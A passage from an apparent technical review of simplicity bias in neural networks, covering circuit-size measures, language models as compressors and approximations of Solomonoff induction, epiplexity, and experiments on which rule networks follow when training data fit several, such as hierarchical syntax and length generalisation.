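*Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) relates the weights to the size of a circuit instead of the length of a program. The circuit consists of AND, OR and NOT gates and approximates a function with real-valued outputs. Since every operation needs its own gate, a short program that runs for a long time can require a large circuit. A preference for small circuits therefore penalises computation as well as description length, as the speed priors do.

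No known algorithm finds the smallest circuit that fits a set of data much faster than trying every possibility. Jacot's argument starts from how fast the circuit has to grow as the error ε shrinks. Suppose the number of gates needed is proportional to ε^(−γ). If γ = 3, halving the error takes eight times as many gates.

When γ is greater than 2, Jacot proves that the functions a circuit can approximate at this rate form a set that is convex up to a constant factor, so the average of any number of them is at most a constant factor harder to approximate. The proof approximates the average from a random sample of the functions, using rough versions of many and precise versions of a few. Convexity matters because a convex optimisation problem has no false minima where a downhill search could get stuck. Jacot estimates from published error rates that γ is about 18 for language models, far above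 2.

Circuits are made of discrete parts, so gradient descent cannot adjust them directly. Jacot therefore looks for a matching measure on the weights of residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to the previous layer's output. A simple version, R, is the sum of each weight's size multiplied by how strongly the output depends on that weight. An approximate calculation shows that one can randomly delete all but about R²/ε² connections, adjust the rest, and change the output by only about ε. If R is 10 and ε is 0.1, about 10,000 connections are enough, however large the original network was.

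Using a more complicated version of R, Jacot proves bounds in both directions. A network with a small R has a small circuit, and a function with a small circuit has a network with a small R if the function is also fairly smooth. The two bounds do not quite meet, so minimising R guarantees only a circuit whose size is at most about the square of the smallest possible size. A function that needs 1,000 gates might therefore get a circuit with a million.

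The smoothness condition changes which functions count as simple. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold needs few gates, but it is not smooth, so keeping R small discourages it. Jacot suspects that the worst cases, where the circuit size is squared, may involve computations whose intermediate steps are highly irregular.

R also differs from the norm that weight decay reduces. According to Jacot, earlier work found that in deep, fully connected networks the sum of squared weights corresponds, at least roughly, to a kind of rank, not to circuit size. Minimising R would need a different training objective, and the version of R in the proof is awkward to differentiate. Jacot next aims to find a measure that avoids these problems and to prove that gradient descent minimises it.

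### From the smallest norm to a trained network

Musat's 2026 theorem describes the smallest norm that any network could achieve, while the results on grokking describe how weight decay moves the weights of a particular network. Together they would explain how ordinary training finds short programs if weight decay were shown to reach that smallest norm. However, Boursier and colleagues prove only that the weights end up near points where no small movement could reduce the norm to first order without raising the training loss. Such a point may be a local minimum, with a norm far above the smallest possible.

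The first phase of training leaves the weights on one connected piece of the set of solutions, and very weak decay keeps them close to it. If the shortest program lies on another piece, weight decay will not move them there. The theorems also apply to different models, since the weights in Musat's looped network change in fixed steps, while the drift requires weights that can change smoothly.

A proof that the best weights are simple helps predict how a trained network will extrapolate only if training can reach those weights. In the parity experiment of Shaw and colleagues, training missed a far shorter solution, although the experiment used a description-length objective rather than plain weight decay.

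## Language models as compressors and universal predictors

Shaw and colleagues had to design a special objective to make a network's training reward short descriptions. Ordinary training already rewards language models for short descriptions of their data, because its loss, the average log loss on the next token, is a code length. Lowering that loss by 0.1 bits shortens the code for a billion tokens by 100 million bits, or 12.5 megabytes. Because of this link between loss and code length, several researchers have proposed that language models approximate Solomonoff induction, which is prediction with the Solomonoff prior.

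### How a predictor becomes a compressor

Giving each token its own codeword would waste bits, since even a nearly certain token would take at least one. Arithmetic coding avoids this by turning the whole message into a single number between 0 and 1. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the method with the message "AIXI", and the first two letters are enough to show how it works.

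The sender divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible first letters in proportion to their probabilities. The model gives A a probability of 0.45, and A gets the part from 0 to 0.45. The sender then divides that part among the possible second letters. After A, the model gives I a probability of 0.6, so "AI" gets 60% of that part, from 0.09 to 0.36. If the message ended there, the sender could transmit the bits 001, which stand for the numbers from 0.125 to 0.25, all within the interval for "AI". A receiver who has the same model and knows the message's length can repeat the divisions and recover both letters.

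The width of the final interval is the product of the probabilities, here 0.27, and log₂(1/0.27) is about 1.9 bits. The code is less than two bits longer than the total log loss, however long the message is. If a model gives a probability of 0.99 to each of 1,000 correct letters, the message takes at most 16 bits, while using a separate codeword for each letter would take at least 1,000.

We can also turn a file compressor such as gzip into a predictor by trying each possible next letter and counting how many bits it adds to the compressed file. A letter that adds three bits gets four times the weight of one that adds five. Delétang and colleagues note that if the compressed length were the Kolmogorov complexity, this method would give Solomonoff's predictor.

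### Compressing photographs with a text model

Delétang and colleagues combined Chinchilla, a 2022 language model with 70 billion weights, with arithmetic coding to compress a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale patches of photographs and recorded speech. Chinchilla handled the data in separate pieces of 2,048 bytes, while the conventional compressors in this table could use the whole file.

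| Compressed size as a percentage of the original | Wikipedia | Photographs | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| LZMA2 (used by 7-Zip) | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 |
| PNG (designed for images) | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC (designed for audio) | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Chinchilla, weights not counted | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |
| Chinchilla, weights counted | 14,008.3 | 14,048.0 | 14,021.0 |

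The paper's abstract gives even lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% for photographs and 16.4% for speech, but the ranking is the same.

Chinchilla's training data consisted of web text, books and code. Delétang and colleagues think it possible but unlikely that the data included some images or recordings encoded as text. They attribute the result to in-context learning, in which a model's predictions improve as it processes more of a sequence, while its weights stay fixed. A much smaller transformer with 3.2 million weights, trained only on Wikipedia, compressed Wikipedia to 17% of its size but more than doubled the size of the photographs and speech. Predicting one kind of text well is therefore not enough to make a model a general compressor.

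Counting Chinchilla's own size reverses the comparison. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up 140 gigabytes, 140 times as much as each dataset. On Wikipedia text it saves about 0.147 bytes per byte compared with LZMA2, so it would have to compress about 950 gigabytes of similar text before the savings matched the size of its weights. The small transformer saves more than its own size on one gigabyte, where the compressed data and the weights together come to 17.7% of the original size. Delétang and colleagues found that the best model size grew with the amount of text, just as more coin tosses justified a more complex model of the coin.

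Whether the weights should count depends on what the receiver already has. If the sender and receiver both have Chinchilla, the smaller figures are the right ones, because they measure how much more information someone with the weights needs to reconstruct the data. In the terms of Ebtekar and colleagues, the weights are then part of the information vantage point, q. The smaller figures are not evidence that Chinchilla plus its code is a short explanation of the photographs for someone who starts with neither. A prequential code would count the length of the training program instead of the length of the weights, but the receiver would have to repeat the training.

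Compression has since become a practical tool for studying language models. According to *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), researchers have found that how well a model compresses data correlates with its performance on other tasks, and have used compression to select training data.

### A formal analogy

In *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, Wan and Mei (2025) argue mathematically that training approximates the Solomonoff prior. For any text x, they construct a program that prints x and then continues it. The program contains the model's weights, the arithmetic code for x, the number of decoding steps and a random seed for the continuation. They then switch to a universal machine that has the weights built in, so the program no longer needs to include them.

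M̄(x) is the sum of 2⁻ᴸ over the programs for all seeds, where L is a program's length. It cannot exceed the Solomonoff prior M(x), which also counts every other program that prints x. Training shortens the arithmetic code, which raises M̄(x) and brings it closer to M(x). Wan and Mei also show that predictions calculated from M̄ approximately match the model's own.

This argument does not show that M̄(x) ever gets close to M(x). Suppose x is the first million binary digits of π, and the model predicts them no better than chance. Then M̄(x) is below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. If a program of 1,000 bits can print those digits, M(x) is at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and Solomonoff's predictor would soon assign a probability near 1 to each correct digit.

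The construction also works for any other predictor. If we replace the language model with a fair coin, the arithmetic code is about as long as the text, and the resulting sum is again below the Solomonoff prior. Sterkenburg raised this difficulty about approximation in general. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites his earlier and stronger conclusion that no computable approximation can have any of the optimality properties of Solomonoff induction.

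Building the weights into the machine also leaves most of the model's description length out of the regret bound. Chinchilla's weights take about 1.1 trillion bits. On a machine chosen before training, the bound would allow Solomonoff's predictor a total log loss that many bits higher than Chinchilla's, so it puts almost no limit on how much their predictions can differ on realistic amounts of data.

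Wan and Mei tested a method, based on their theory, for choosing the examples in a prompt. The model classified texts better when the examples were chosen from those on which it had been least confident than when they were ones on which it had been confident. The benefit was largest for smaller models. The result supports the selection method but hardly tests the theory, since many accounts of learning imply that one learns more from uncertain cases.

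### Training on the outputs of random programs

A more direct approach is to train a network on data sampled from the Solomonoff prior. This prior is by definition the distribution of a universal machine's outputs when its input is a series of coin tosses. A network that learned to predict such data perfectly would therefore make Solomonoff's predictions without searching through programs each time.

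In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried this with random programs in a language of seven instructions. Some programs never stop, so they limited each one to 1,000 steps, 200 memory cells and 256 output symbols from an alphabet of 17. They trained transformers and several kinds of recurrent network. The latter read a sequence one symbol at a time and update an internal memory. Each network trained on 64 million sequences, in batches of 128.

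Larger networks predicted better, and sequences from longer programs were harder to predict. Nobody can compute the ideal loss, so Grau-Moya and colleagues calculated an upper limit on it. They took the program that had produced each test sequence, removed instructions that cancelled out or had no effect, and used minus the logarithm of the remaining program's probability. All the networks had a loss below this limit, although they were not given the programs. However, the limit is loose because shorter programs may print the same sequence, and the ideal predictor uses all of them. A network's loss could therefore be below the limit and still be far from ideal.

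Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on a simpler kind of data, generated by variable-order Markov sources, in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend on a varying number of previous symbols. An algorithm called context tree weighting computes the best possible Bayesian mixture over these sources, which allowed an exact comparison. The largest transformer and the largest LSTM, a type of recurrent network, matched the algorithm's performance. This is good evidence that training can produce a Bayesian mixture over many hypotheses, at least when the hypotheses are this simple.

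The evidence for general prediction is weaker. After training on random programs, transformers were only slightly more accurate on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. In separate experiments, transformers trained on the tasks themselves or on the Markov sources failed on test sequences four times as long as those in training. A short program that prints a pattern usually continues it to any length, so a close approximation of Solomonoff induction should not fail in this way.

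The programs need not come from fair coin tosses, because almost any computable random source gives a universal prior. Grau-Moya and colleagues used this freedom to increase the share of interesting programs by a factor of 137. The same freedom means that universality does not determine which patterns the network will favour. Grau-Moya and colleagues add that random programs may rarely produce the patterns that matter to people, whereas language models learn from text that people wrote.

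According to Ebtekar and colleagues, Aditya Cowsik and colleagues extended this method in 2026 by evolving the generator of random programs together with the network. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the synthetic data in these experiments cannot fully explain why a network succeeds on unseen inputs. A network can fit all its training sequences, even ones drawn from Solomonoff's prior, and still behave arbitrarily on others.

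In the 2024 experiment, the network was trained on 64 million sequences over an alphabet of 17 symbols. That alphabet allows about 410 million different openings of seven symbols, so the network cannot have seen most of them. The predictor with the lowest possible training loss reproduces the exact frequencies in the training sequences, but those frequencies give no prediction for an unseen opening. If the network predicts well there, its architecture and training procedure must have supplied a suitable bias. Grau-Moya and colleagues say that their convergence results assume unlimited data and a network that can represent and learn the right distribution, and that with limited data the network's inductive bias matters.

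### Learning from examples in the prompt

Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, connect in-context learning to simplicity without using random programs. They treat the trained model as a learning algorithm that takes the examples in its context and predicts the next one. The total log loss on a dataset placed in the context is the length of a prequential code for that dataset. Training on many datasets adjusts the weights to make this code short on average, so it trains the model to learn quickly.

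Predicting each example before it is revealed is a different goal from fitting examples the model has already been given. Suppose the context contains ten points on a line. A model scored on how well it reproduces those points could copy them, and its prediction for an eleventh could be anything. If the model is instead scored on its prediction of each point before that point is revealed, it cannot copy, and it has to infer the line from the first few points to get a short code.

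The functions modulo 19 show what kind of simplicity this produces. Suppose every training dataset lists the 19 values of some straight line, and all 361 lines are equally common. The first two values take 4.25 bits each and determine the line. A model that has learned the pattern needs no more bits for the other 17 values, so the whole function takes 8.5 bits instead of 80.7.

If every training function instead comes from the rival class, x³ − 4x² plus a straight line, the best model again needs 8.5 bits per function. Given that 4, 8 and 11 map to themselves, it now predicts that 0 maps to 9. In both cases, the model assigns higher probability to functions that are easy to encode given the problems it trained on. It can favour short programs, but only if the training problems or the network's own bias favour them.

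Elmoznino and colleagues argue formally that the Kolmogorov complexity of a dataset is at most the length of its prequential code plus the length of a description of the learner. Next-token training shortens the code but not the learner's description. They reply that a model trained on many different datasets cannot succeed by memorising one. If the model takes 10 million bits to describe and learns from a million datasets, its description adds only 10 bits per dataset. This is a reasonable answer for datasets like those in training, but it gives no guarantee for a new kind of problem.

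Experiments tested the theory on linear functions, sums of sine waves and a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind. Models trained to predict the next item generalised better than models trained only to reduce the error on examples they had already seen. The experiments also showed that current in-context learners can underfit their examples and fail on new kinds of task.

Testing directly whether a model favours the simplest rule requires data that fit several rules. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) describes such a test, based on a list of 11,250 rules for generating binary sequences. Each predictor is given the first 16 bits of a sequence that several rules could have produced and must predict the next 64. Because the list is finite, one can calculate exactly what a predictor that favours short descriptions would do.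 However, the neural network in this test is a small transformer trained for the task, so its performance is not direct evidence of whether large pretrained models favour the simplest rule.

### Structure under limited computation

Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run, which gives odd results for some kinds of learning. AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for chess and other board games, learned by playing against itself, with no examples of human play. The game rules and learning procedure are easy to describe, so the trained weights have a short description, namely a program that runs the procedure. Yet those weights hold megabytes of useful knowledge that nobody could have obtained from the rules without an enormous amount of computation.

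Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure of structure that takes this limit into account. They start from a two-part code but allow only programs that finish within a time limit T. For data X from some random source, they choose the program P that minimises

|P| + the average of log₂(1/P(X)),

where |P| is the program's length in bits and P(X) is the probability it gives to the data. The length of the best program is the epiplexity of the data. The average log loss that remains is the time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to anyone with that much time.

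For example, the best program for n fair coin tosses gives every sequence the same probability. That program is short, so the epiplexity is low, but the time-bounded entropy is about n bits. Both are low for a strictly alternating sequence.

A pseudorandom generator shows how the time limit can matter. It is a short program that stretches a random seed into a much longer string. Suppose it turns 256 random bits into a million. For someone with unlimited time, the string contains only 256 bits of randomness, because she could try every seed. If the generator is secure, no efficient program can distinguish its output from coin tosses. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for an observer limited to polynomial time, the output of such a generator has nearly the maximum entropy and almost no epiplexity. Cryptographers widely believe secure generators exist, but no one has proved it.

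### Three rules for a row of cells

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, each cell takes a value that depends on its own current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight combinations of values, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps, given a random starting state.

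| Rule | New value of each cell | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour | Low | Low |
| 30 | 1 if exactly one of these holds: the left neighbour is 1; the cell or its right neighbour is 1 | High | Low |
| 54 | 1 if exactly one of these holds: the cell is 1; at least one neighbour is 1 | Medium | High |

Under rule 15, every step shifts the row one place to the right and flips every value. After 48 steps the flips cancel, and each cell away from the edge has the starting value of the cell 48 places to its left. The transformers quickly learned to predict the result. With rule 30, they made no progress and could predict the final states no better than random data. With rule 54, their predictions kept improving slowly with more computation, because the patterns are complicated but partly predictable.

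Each of the three rules takes eight bits to specify, so the Kolmogorov complexity of the final state, given the initial state, is about equally small for all of them. The rules differ only when computation is limited. This also helps explain why synthetic data can be useful even though a short program generated them. A learner that cannot run the program backwards or take shortcuts through it may still find structure in its output.

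However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of time. Running any of these rules for 48 steps takes only 3,072 cell updates, far less work than a transformer does to predict the output. If the time limit allows that many updates, a short program can predict rule 30 perfectly, so its output is not random by the formal definition. The high entropy in the table reflects what transformers can learn by ordinary training. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that they use neural networks because they cannot search all programs. They also suggest that other differences in computation may matter for machine learning, such as whether a model takes a fixed number of successive steps or can vary the number by writing out intermediate steps. When they ran rule 30 for only eight steps, a transformer learned to predict the result perfectly.

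One method of estimating epiplexity adds up how far the loss on each new item exceeded the final model's loss, much as the 2025 work on compute-optimal models did. A more rigorous method trains one network on samples from another and counts the bits needed to specify those samples. The first method usually gives values several times larger, but the two sets of values correlate well.

### Order, format and extrapolation

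The total information in two pieces of data does not depend on their order if computation is unlimited, but it can for real learners. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers on chess games with either the moves or the final position first. It is straightforward to work out the final position from the moves, but hard to infer the moves from the final position. Putting the position first gave a higher loss but also a higher epiplexity, meaning that the model learned more structure from the same games.

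Delétang and colleagues found that compression also depends on how the text is represented. They compared text split into single characters with text split into tokens from a vocabulary of 20,000, which preserves it exactly. Tokens improved compression by a transformer with 200,000 weights, from 22.9% to 19.3% of the original size, but made it worse for one with 38 million, from 6.4% to 9.0%.

Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee good performance on other tasks, because the structure a model learns may be irrelevant to those tasks. Their theorems also give only a weak lower bound on how much structure data can contain. Assuming that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, they prove that epiplexity can grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length, which is much slower than the growth they measure on some natural data.

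The shortest program that generates the data may therefore be a poor guide to how a learner with limited computation will extrapolate. Someone who identified rule 54 and had time to run it could predict the row after 48 steps or 480. A network that instead learns a longer list of regularities may predict well at 48 steps and fail at 480, even though an eight-bit rule generated all its training data.

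## Experiments in which the training data fit more than one rule

A network that predicts a cellular automaton well after 48 steps but fails after 480 has learned something that agrees with the true rule only on inputs like its training data. Researchers can create such cases on purpose by training a network on data that fit two known rules, then testing it on inputs where the rules disagree. A useful theory of simplicity bias should predict which rule the network will follow.

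### A cheap feature and a better one

Suppose a network can predict labels from either of two features. A model that uses the simpler feature takes 10 bits to describe and has a loss of 0.20 bits per example. A model that uses the more predictive feature takes 200 bits to describe and has a loss of 0.05 bits per example. With n examples, the two-part codes are 10 + 0.20n and 200 + 0.05n bits long. The simpler feature gives the shorter code at 1,000 examples (210 bits versus 250), but the more predictive feature does at 2,000 (300 bits versus 410). The lengths are equal at about 1,270 examples, so a learner that minimises description length should switch features there.

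If both models predicted every label perfectly, their code lengths would stay at 10 and 200 bits however many examples were added, so more data of the same kind would never change the choice between them.

Marty and colleagues tested the predicted switch on coloured pictures of handwritten digits. The network had to classify each digit as below 5 or at least 5, and each picture could contain three clues: the digit's shape, its colour, and a "watermark", a random pattern in the last column of pixels that identified which of two groups the picture belonged to. Red meant a high digit in one group and a low digit in the other, so a network that had memorised the watermarks could combine them with the colour to determine the label.

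In one set-up there were no useful watermarks, the colour matched the label in 75% of pictures, and the shape always did. The best prediction from colour alone has a loss of 0.81 bits per picture, while a perfect reading of the shape has none, so the theory predicts a switch from colour to shape. In a second set-up the two groups were equally common, which made colour useless by itself, and 15% of the labels were flipped. Reading the shape leaves a loss of at least 0.61 bits, but a network that memorises all 100 watermarks can reach zero, so the theory predicts a switch from shape to watermarks.

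To predict when networks would switch from one feature to the other, Marty and colleagues needed a description length for each model. They estimated it by training networks on versions of the data in which only one feature was informative and measuring the part of the prequential code length due to learning. They then trained networks on all the features together and recorded the training-set size at which reliance on one feature overtook reliance on the other. The predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976 across settings with different amounts of noise and different numbers of watermarks. The networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts an abrupt switch.

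The measure of simplicity was fixed in advance, without using the networks whose behaviour it predicted, but it came from networks of the same kind. A feature counts as simple here if this architecture learns it from few examples, and we would expect networks to prefer such a feature early on even without a theory of compression. The experiment is good evidence for the trade-off between a model's length and its fit, but it does not explain why colour is simpler than shape for these networks.

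The second set-up also shows that more data can make extrapolation worse. The networks relied on shape most with intermediate-sized training sets, but with larger ones they switched to the watermarks, which would mislead them on pictures from an unfamiliar group.

### Prompts that break one of two rules

When two rules fit the training data perfectly, a learner's choice between them can depend only on its inductive bias. Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, built such cases from artificial languages that each combine two rules. In one language, every string has equal numbers of a's and b's, and all the a's come first, as in aaabbb. The prompt bbaab already breaks the ordering rule, but adding one more a would still make the numbers equal. No training string begins this way, so how a model completes the prompt does not affect its training loss.

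Mészáros and colleagues adapted the Solomonoff prior to describe what an ideal learner would do. In their version, each hypothesis gives next-symbol probabilities after every possible prompt, including prompts that never occur in training. The training strings change the weights of the hypotheses, and the weighted mixture then completes the prompt. In ordinary Solomonoff prediction, enough data make the initial weights irrelevant, but here they still matter however much data there are. For example, suppose two hypotheses agree on all possible training strings but disagree about how to complete bbaab. If their shortest programs are 40 and 45 bits long, the first still has 32 times the weight of the second after a billion strings.

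The table gives the percentage of completions that followed the rule the prompt had left intact, averaged over five random seeds. A seed fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights. Mamba is a recent architecture that, like an LSTM, updates a compact memory as it processes the sequence.

| Language | Rule left intact | Chance | LSTM | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
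| Starts with b, even number of a's | Even number of a's | 50.0 | 86.2 | 59.1 | 44.5 |
| b's, then an even number of a's | Even number of a's | 50.0 | 100.0 | 95.9 | 6.7 |
| a's, then as many b's | Equal numbers | 15.4 | 37.6 | 29.6 | 65.7 |
| Nested brackets and parentheses | Brackets paired and nested | 12.7 | 54.3 | 64.4 | 98.0 |
| a's, then as many b's, then as many c's | Equal numbers | 0.3 | 6.8 | 9.9 | 18.7 |
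| Paired brackets and parentheses, in any order | Brackets paired | 12.7 | 100.0 | 68.4 | 98.0 |

The transformer extrapolated the equal-numbers rule better than the LSTM, but the LSTM did better on the even-numbers rule. No single measure of program length applied to all architectures can predict both results. The transformer also did badly on ordinary prompts in the first two languages (39% and 16% of completions had an even number of a's), so its low scores there are not really failures to extrapolate. Mészáros and colleagues selected the highest accuracies for each model, so the figures somewhat overstate how well the models did.

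They did not calculate the complexity of any rule, so the ideal learner makes no definite prediction about these results. They do argue informally that it explains why the transformer first learned to put the a's before the b's and only later to make their numbers equal. They suggest that the ordering rule has the shorter program.

Another possible reason for that order is that gradient descent started with the rule that lowered the loss more, whichever rule had the shorter program. Of the 256 eight-letter strings of a's and b's, nine have every a before every b, while 70 have equal numbers of each. Learning the ordering rule first therefore reduces the bits needed to encode a string that fits it from 8 to 3.2, while learning the equality rule first reduces them only to 6.1.

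### Questions formed by word order or sentence structure

A much older test of this kind uses English questions. Moving "does" to the front turns "The cat does chase the birds that do sing" into a question. This example fits both a linear rule, which moves the first auxiliary verb in the sentence, and a hierarchical rule, which moves the main clause's auxiliary. The rules disagree about "The cat that doesn't sleep does chase the birds". The linear rule produces "Doesn't the cat that sleep does chase the birds?", while the hierarchical rule correctly moves "does".

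Noam Chomsky argued that children choose the hierarchical rule over the linear one even though they hear few sentences that distinguish the two. In 2020, Thomas McCoy and colleagues found that ordinary recurrent networks did not choose the hierarchical rule, and *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) reported the same of transformers. In 2023, Shikhar Murty and colleagues found that transformers could come to follow the hierarchical rule if training continued long after they had fitted the data.

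Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, traced much of the disagreement to the training objective. The earlier networks were trained only to produce the question from the statement, whereas Murty's were trained to predict every word of both. They compared five objectives on five grammatical tasks, and only the objective of predicting every word consistently led to the hierarchical rule. On English questions, models trained with this objective chose the right auxiliary in about 75% of the cases where the two rules give different answers, averaged over five seeds.

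Ahuja and colleagues suggest that simplicity can favour the hierarchical rule when we compare descriptions of everything the network has to predict, even though the linear rule, "move the first auxiliary", is shorter on its own. Suppose the linear rule takes 20 bits, a description of sentence structure takes 90, and the hierarchical rule takes 10 more once that description is available. If the network only has to choose the auxiliary, the linear rule gives the shorter description, at 20 bits to 100. But if predicting all the other words already justifies the 90 bits, both descriptions include them, and the hierarchical rule gives the shorter total, at 100 bits to 110.

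### Measuring the simplicity of a grammar

Ahuja and colleagues checked this idea on a simpler task, making a verb agree with its subject. In "the keys to the cabinet are here", the verb agrees with "keys", as the hierarchical rule requires. The linear rule would make it agree with the nearest noun, "cabinet". They wrote a grammar for each rule and scored it with a Bayesian prior that lowers a grammar's probability for every extra category or rule. For comparison, they added a grammar that lists the training sentences and one that lets any kind of word follow any other. The negative logarithm of each probability is the length of a two-part code, given here in nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

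| Grammar | Length of grammar | Length of data | Total, 120 sentence types | Total, 12 sentence types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 367 | 639 | 1,006 | 203 |
| Linear | 619 | 616 | 1,235 | 220 |
| List of sentences | 4,567 | 574 | 5,141 | 311 |
| Anything follows anything | 58 | 2,297 | 2,355 | 172 |

The two middle columns are for the larger dataset. A sentence type is a pattern of word categories, such as "determiner, singular noun, verb". With 120 types, the hierarchical grammar has the shortest total, and transformers trained on sentences of those types followed the hierarchical rule almost perfectly. With 12 types, the grammar that allows anything has the shortest total, and transformers showed no preference for either rule, choosing the hierarchical verb about half the time.

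Ahuja and colleagues took their scoring method from a 2011 study by Perfors and colleagues of how children learn language, so they did not invent it to suit their networks. They also tried 49 variants of the prior, and the larger dataset always favoured the hierarchical grammar over the linear one. They describe the result as a correlation and do not claim that the networks contain these grammars. The evidence for the correlation is thin because it comes from only two datasets. The smaller dataset also fits the theory poorly, because the hierarchical grammar still beats the linear one there by 17 nats, yet the networks did not prefer it. A grammar that lets anything follow anything would be a poor description of a network that had learned agreement on its training sentences.

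A larger problem is that the calculation counts each sentence type once, whereas the networks trained on 50,000 sentences, or about 417 for each of the 120 types. If every type counts k times, the data column grows k-fold and the grammar column stays the same. The linear grammar fits the data slightly better than the hierarchical one, by 23 nats each time the 120 types are counted, so its total is shorter from k = 11. From k = 95, the list of sentences is shorter than either. A learner that minimised the code for its actual training sentences would therefore have memorised the 120 types and given no probability to any new one. Simplicity predicts the hierarchical rule only if each type is counted once, and nothing in the networks' training makes them count that way.

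### Different rules from different random seeds

Predicting every word is not enough to produce the hierarchical rule. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) used that objective throughout and varied the data, training 50 transformers from different seeds in each condition. Besides questions, most of the training sets contained statements that the network only had to copy. In some statements, a clause separated the subject from its verb, as in "the cat that doesn't sleep does chase the birds". In others, every additional clause came at the end.

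None of the 50 networks learned the hierarchical rule for questions when the copied statements all had clauses at the end, or when there were no statements to copy. The networks strongly favoured that rule when the copied statements all had clauses in the middle. All of them answered ordinary test questions perfectly in every condition. The copied statements are not questions, so they cannot contradict the linear rule. But when the clauses are in the middle, nearby words no longer predict the verb, which makes sentence structure worth describing, as the argument about shared description lengths requires.

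With certain combinations of statements in the training data, some runs settled on the hierarchical rule and others on the linear one, although they differed only in their random seed. Every run that settled ended with either 0% or 100% accuracy on the questions that distinguish the two rules. The remaining runs kept switching between the rules, while their accuracy on ordinary questions stayed perfect.

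A measure of simplicity that depends only on the data and the architecture has the same value for every seed, so at best it can predict the proportion of runs that follow each rule. Suppose each run were a random draw in which one more bit of complexity halves a rule's probability. If 40 of 50 runs followed one rule and 10 the other, the rules would differ by two bits. With a difference of 10 bits, the less probable rule would appear about once in a thousand runs. The grammar calculation above gave an advantage of 229 nats, or 330 bits, which fits the near-perfect result on that dataset but would be far too large for any data on which different seeds lead to different rules. Nobody has made the same calculation for questions, because grammars that relate pairs of sentences are harder to construct.

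The number of different sentence structures among the copied statements also affected what the networks learned. With fewer than five, the networks memorised those structures and did not extrapolate to others. Between five and 20, training was unstable. From about 50 upwards, the networks reliably learned a general rule. In description-length terms, a list of special cases takes fewer bits to encode than a general rule until the list grows long enough. However, Qin and colleagues define diversity by counting structures, and did not calculate code lengths or predict these thresholds.

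A trained network may also contain both rules. Ahuja and colleagues took a transformer partway through training, when it got 30% of the deciding questions right, and searched for attention heads they could remove without changing any weights. One selection left a smaller network that followed the hierarchical rule and got every deciding question right, while another left one that followed the linear rule, got them all wrong and still answered ordinary questions perfectly. The researchers could find both smaller networks for most of training, even as the whole network moved towards the hierarchical rule. When they added 10,000 training examples that only the hierarchical rule fits, they could no longer find the linear network.

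Experiments on natural language have given less consistent results. *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) trained networks on speech addressed to children. Learning to predict the next word before learning to form questions made hierarchical behaviour slightly more common in LSTMs and less common in transformers.

### Inputs longer than any in training

When training strings have a maximum length, they always fit more than one rule. Suppose a network learns from strings of up to 20 bits whether the number of 1s is odd. The examples fit both the parity rule and a version of it that ignores every bit after the twentieth. In an ordinary programming language the parity rule is shorter, since it does not need to include the number 20. If the network prefers short programs, it should therefore handle strings of 40 bits. Transformers with standard training usually fail at this, as in the parity experiment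 of Shaw and colleagues.

In 2023, Hattie Zhou and colleagues proposed writing the programs in RASP-L, a language built from operations that transformers can perform easily. RASP-L is a restricted version of a language that Gail Weiss and colleagues designed in 2021 to describe how transformers compute. Zhou and colleagues conjectured that a transformer tends to handle inputs longer than those it was trained on when a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length.

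Parity shows why the choice of language matters. An ordinary program computes it by reading through the string and flipping a bit at each 1. An LSTM can do the same because it updates a memory at each symbol. A transformer cannot run this loop because it processes all positions in parallel through a fixed number of layers. But it can average over all positions in one operation, so it can easily tell whether 1s outnumber 0s. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that the difficulty with parity explains their transformer's poor results on the two languages with an even number of a's.

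The strongest evidence for the conjecture comes from changing how the network writes its answer. Zhou and colleagues added symbols or intermediate steps to the formats for addition and parity so that the tasks had short RASP-L programs, and transformers then extrapolated to longer inputs. The underlying function is the same, so its ordinary Kolmogorov complexity hardly changes. A measure based on the transformer's own operations predicts the improvement, unlike one based on a general-purpose language.

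Zhou and colleagues fixed their measure only partly in advance. When they decided which operations to allow, researchers already knew that parity and addition were hard for transformers. People also write the programs by hand, so failing to find a short one does not prove that none exists.

Xinting Huang and colleagues proved a version of the conjecture in 2024. Their idealised learner considers the transformers that fit every input up to some length and chooses one that nearly minimises a particular penalty on complexity. For a precisely defined class of functions, this learner also gets longer inputs right once the training inputs are long enough. In 2025, Zachary Izzo and colleagues gave the first numerical bounds on how long the training inputs must be. Both results replace gradient descent with an idealised learner, so they show what a suitable preference for simplicity would achieve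 but leave open how closely ordinary training follows it.

### Bad advice on one topic and bad behaviour on many

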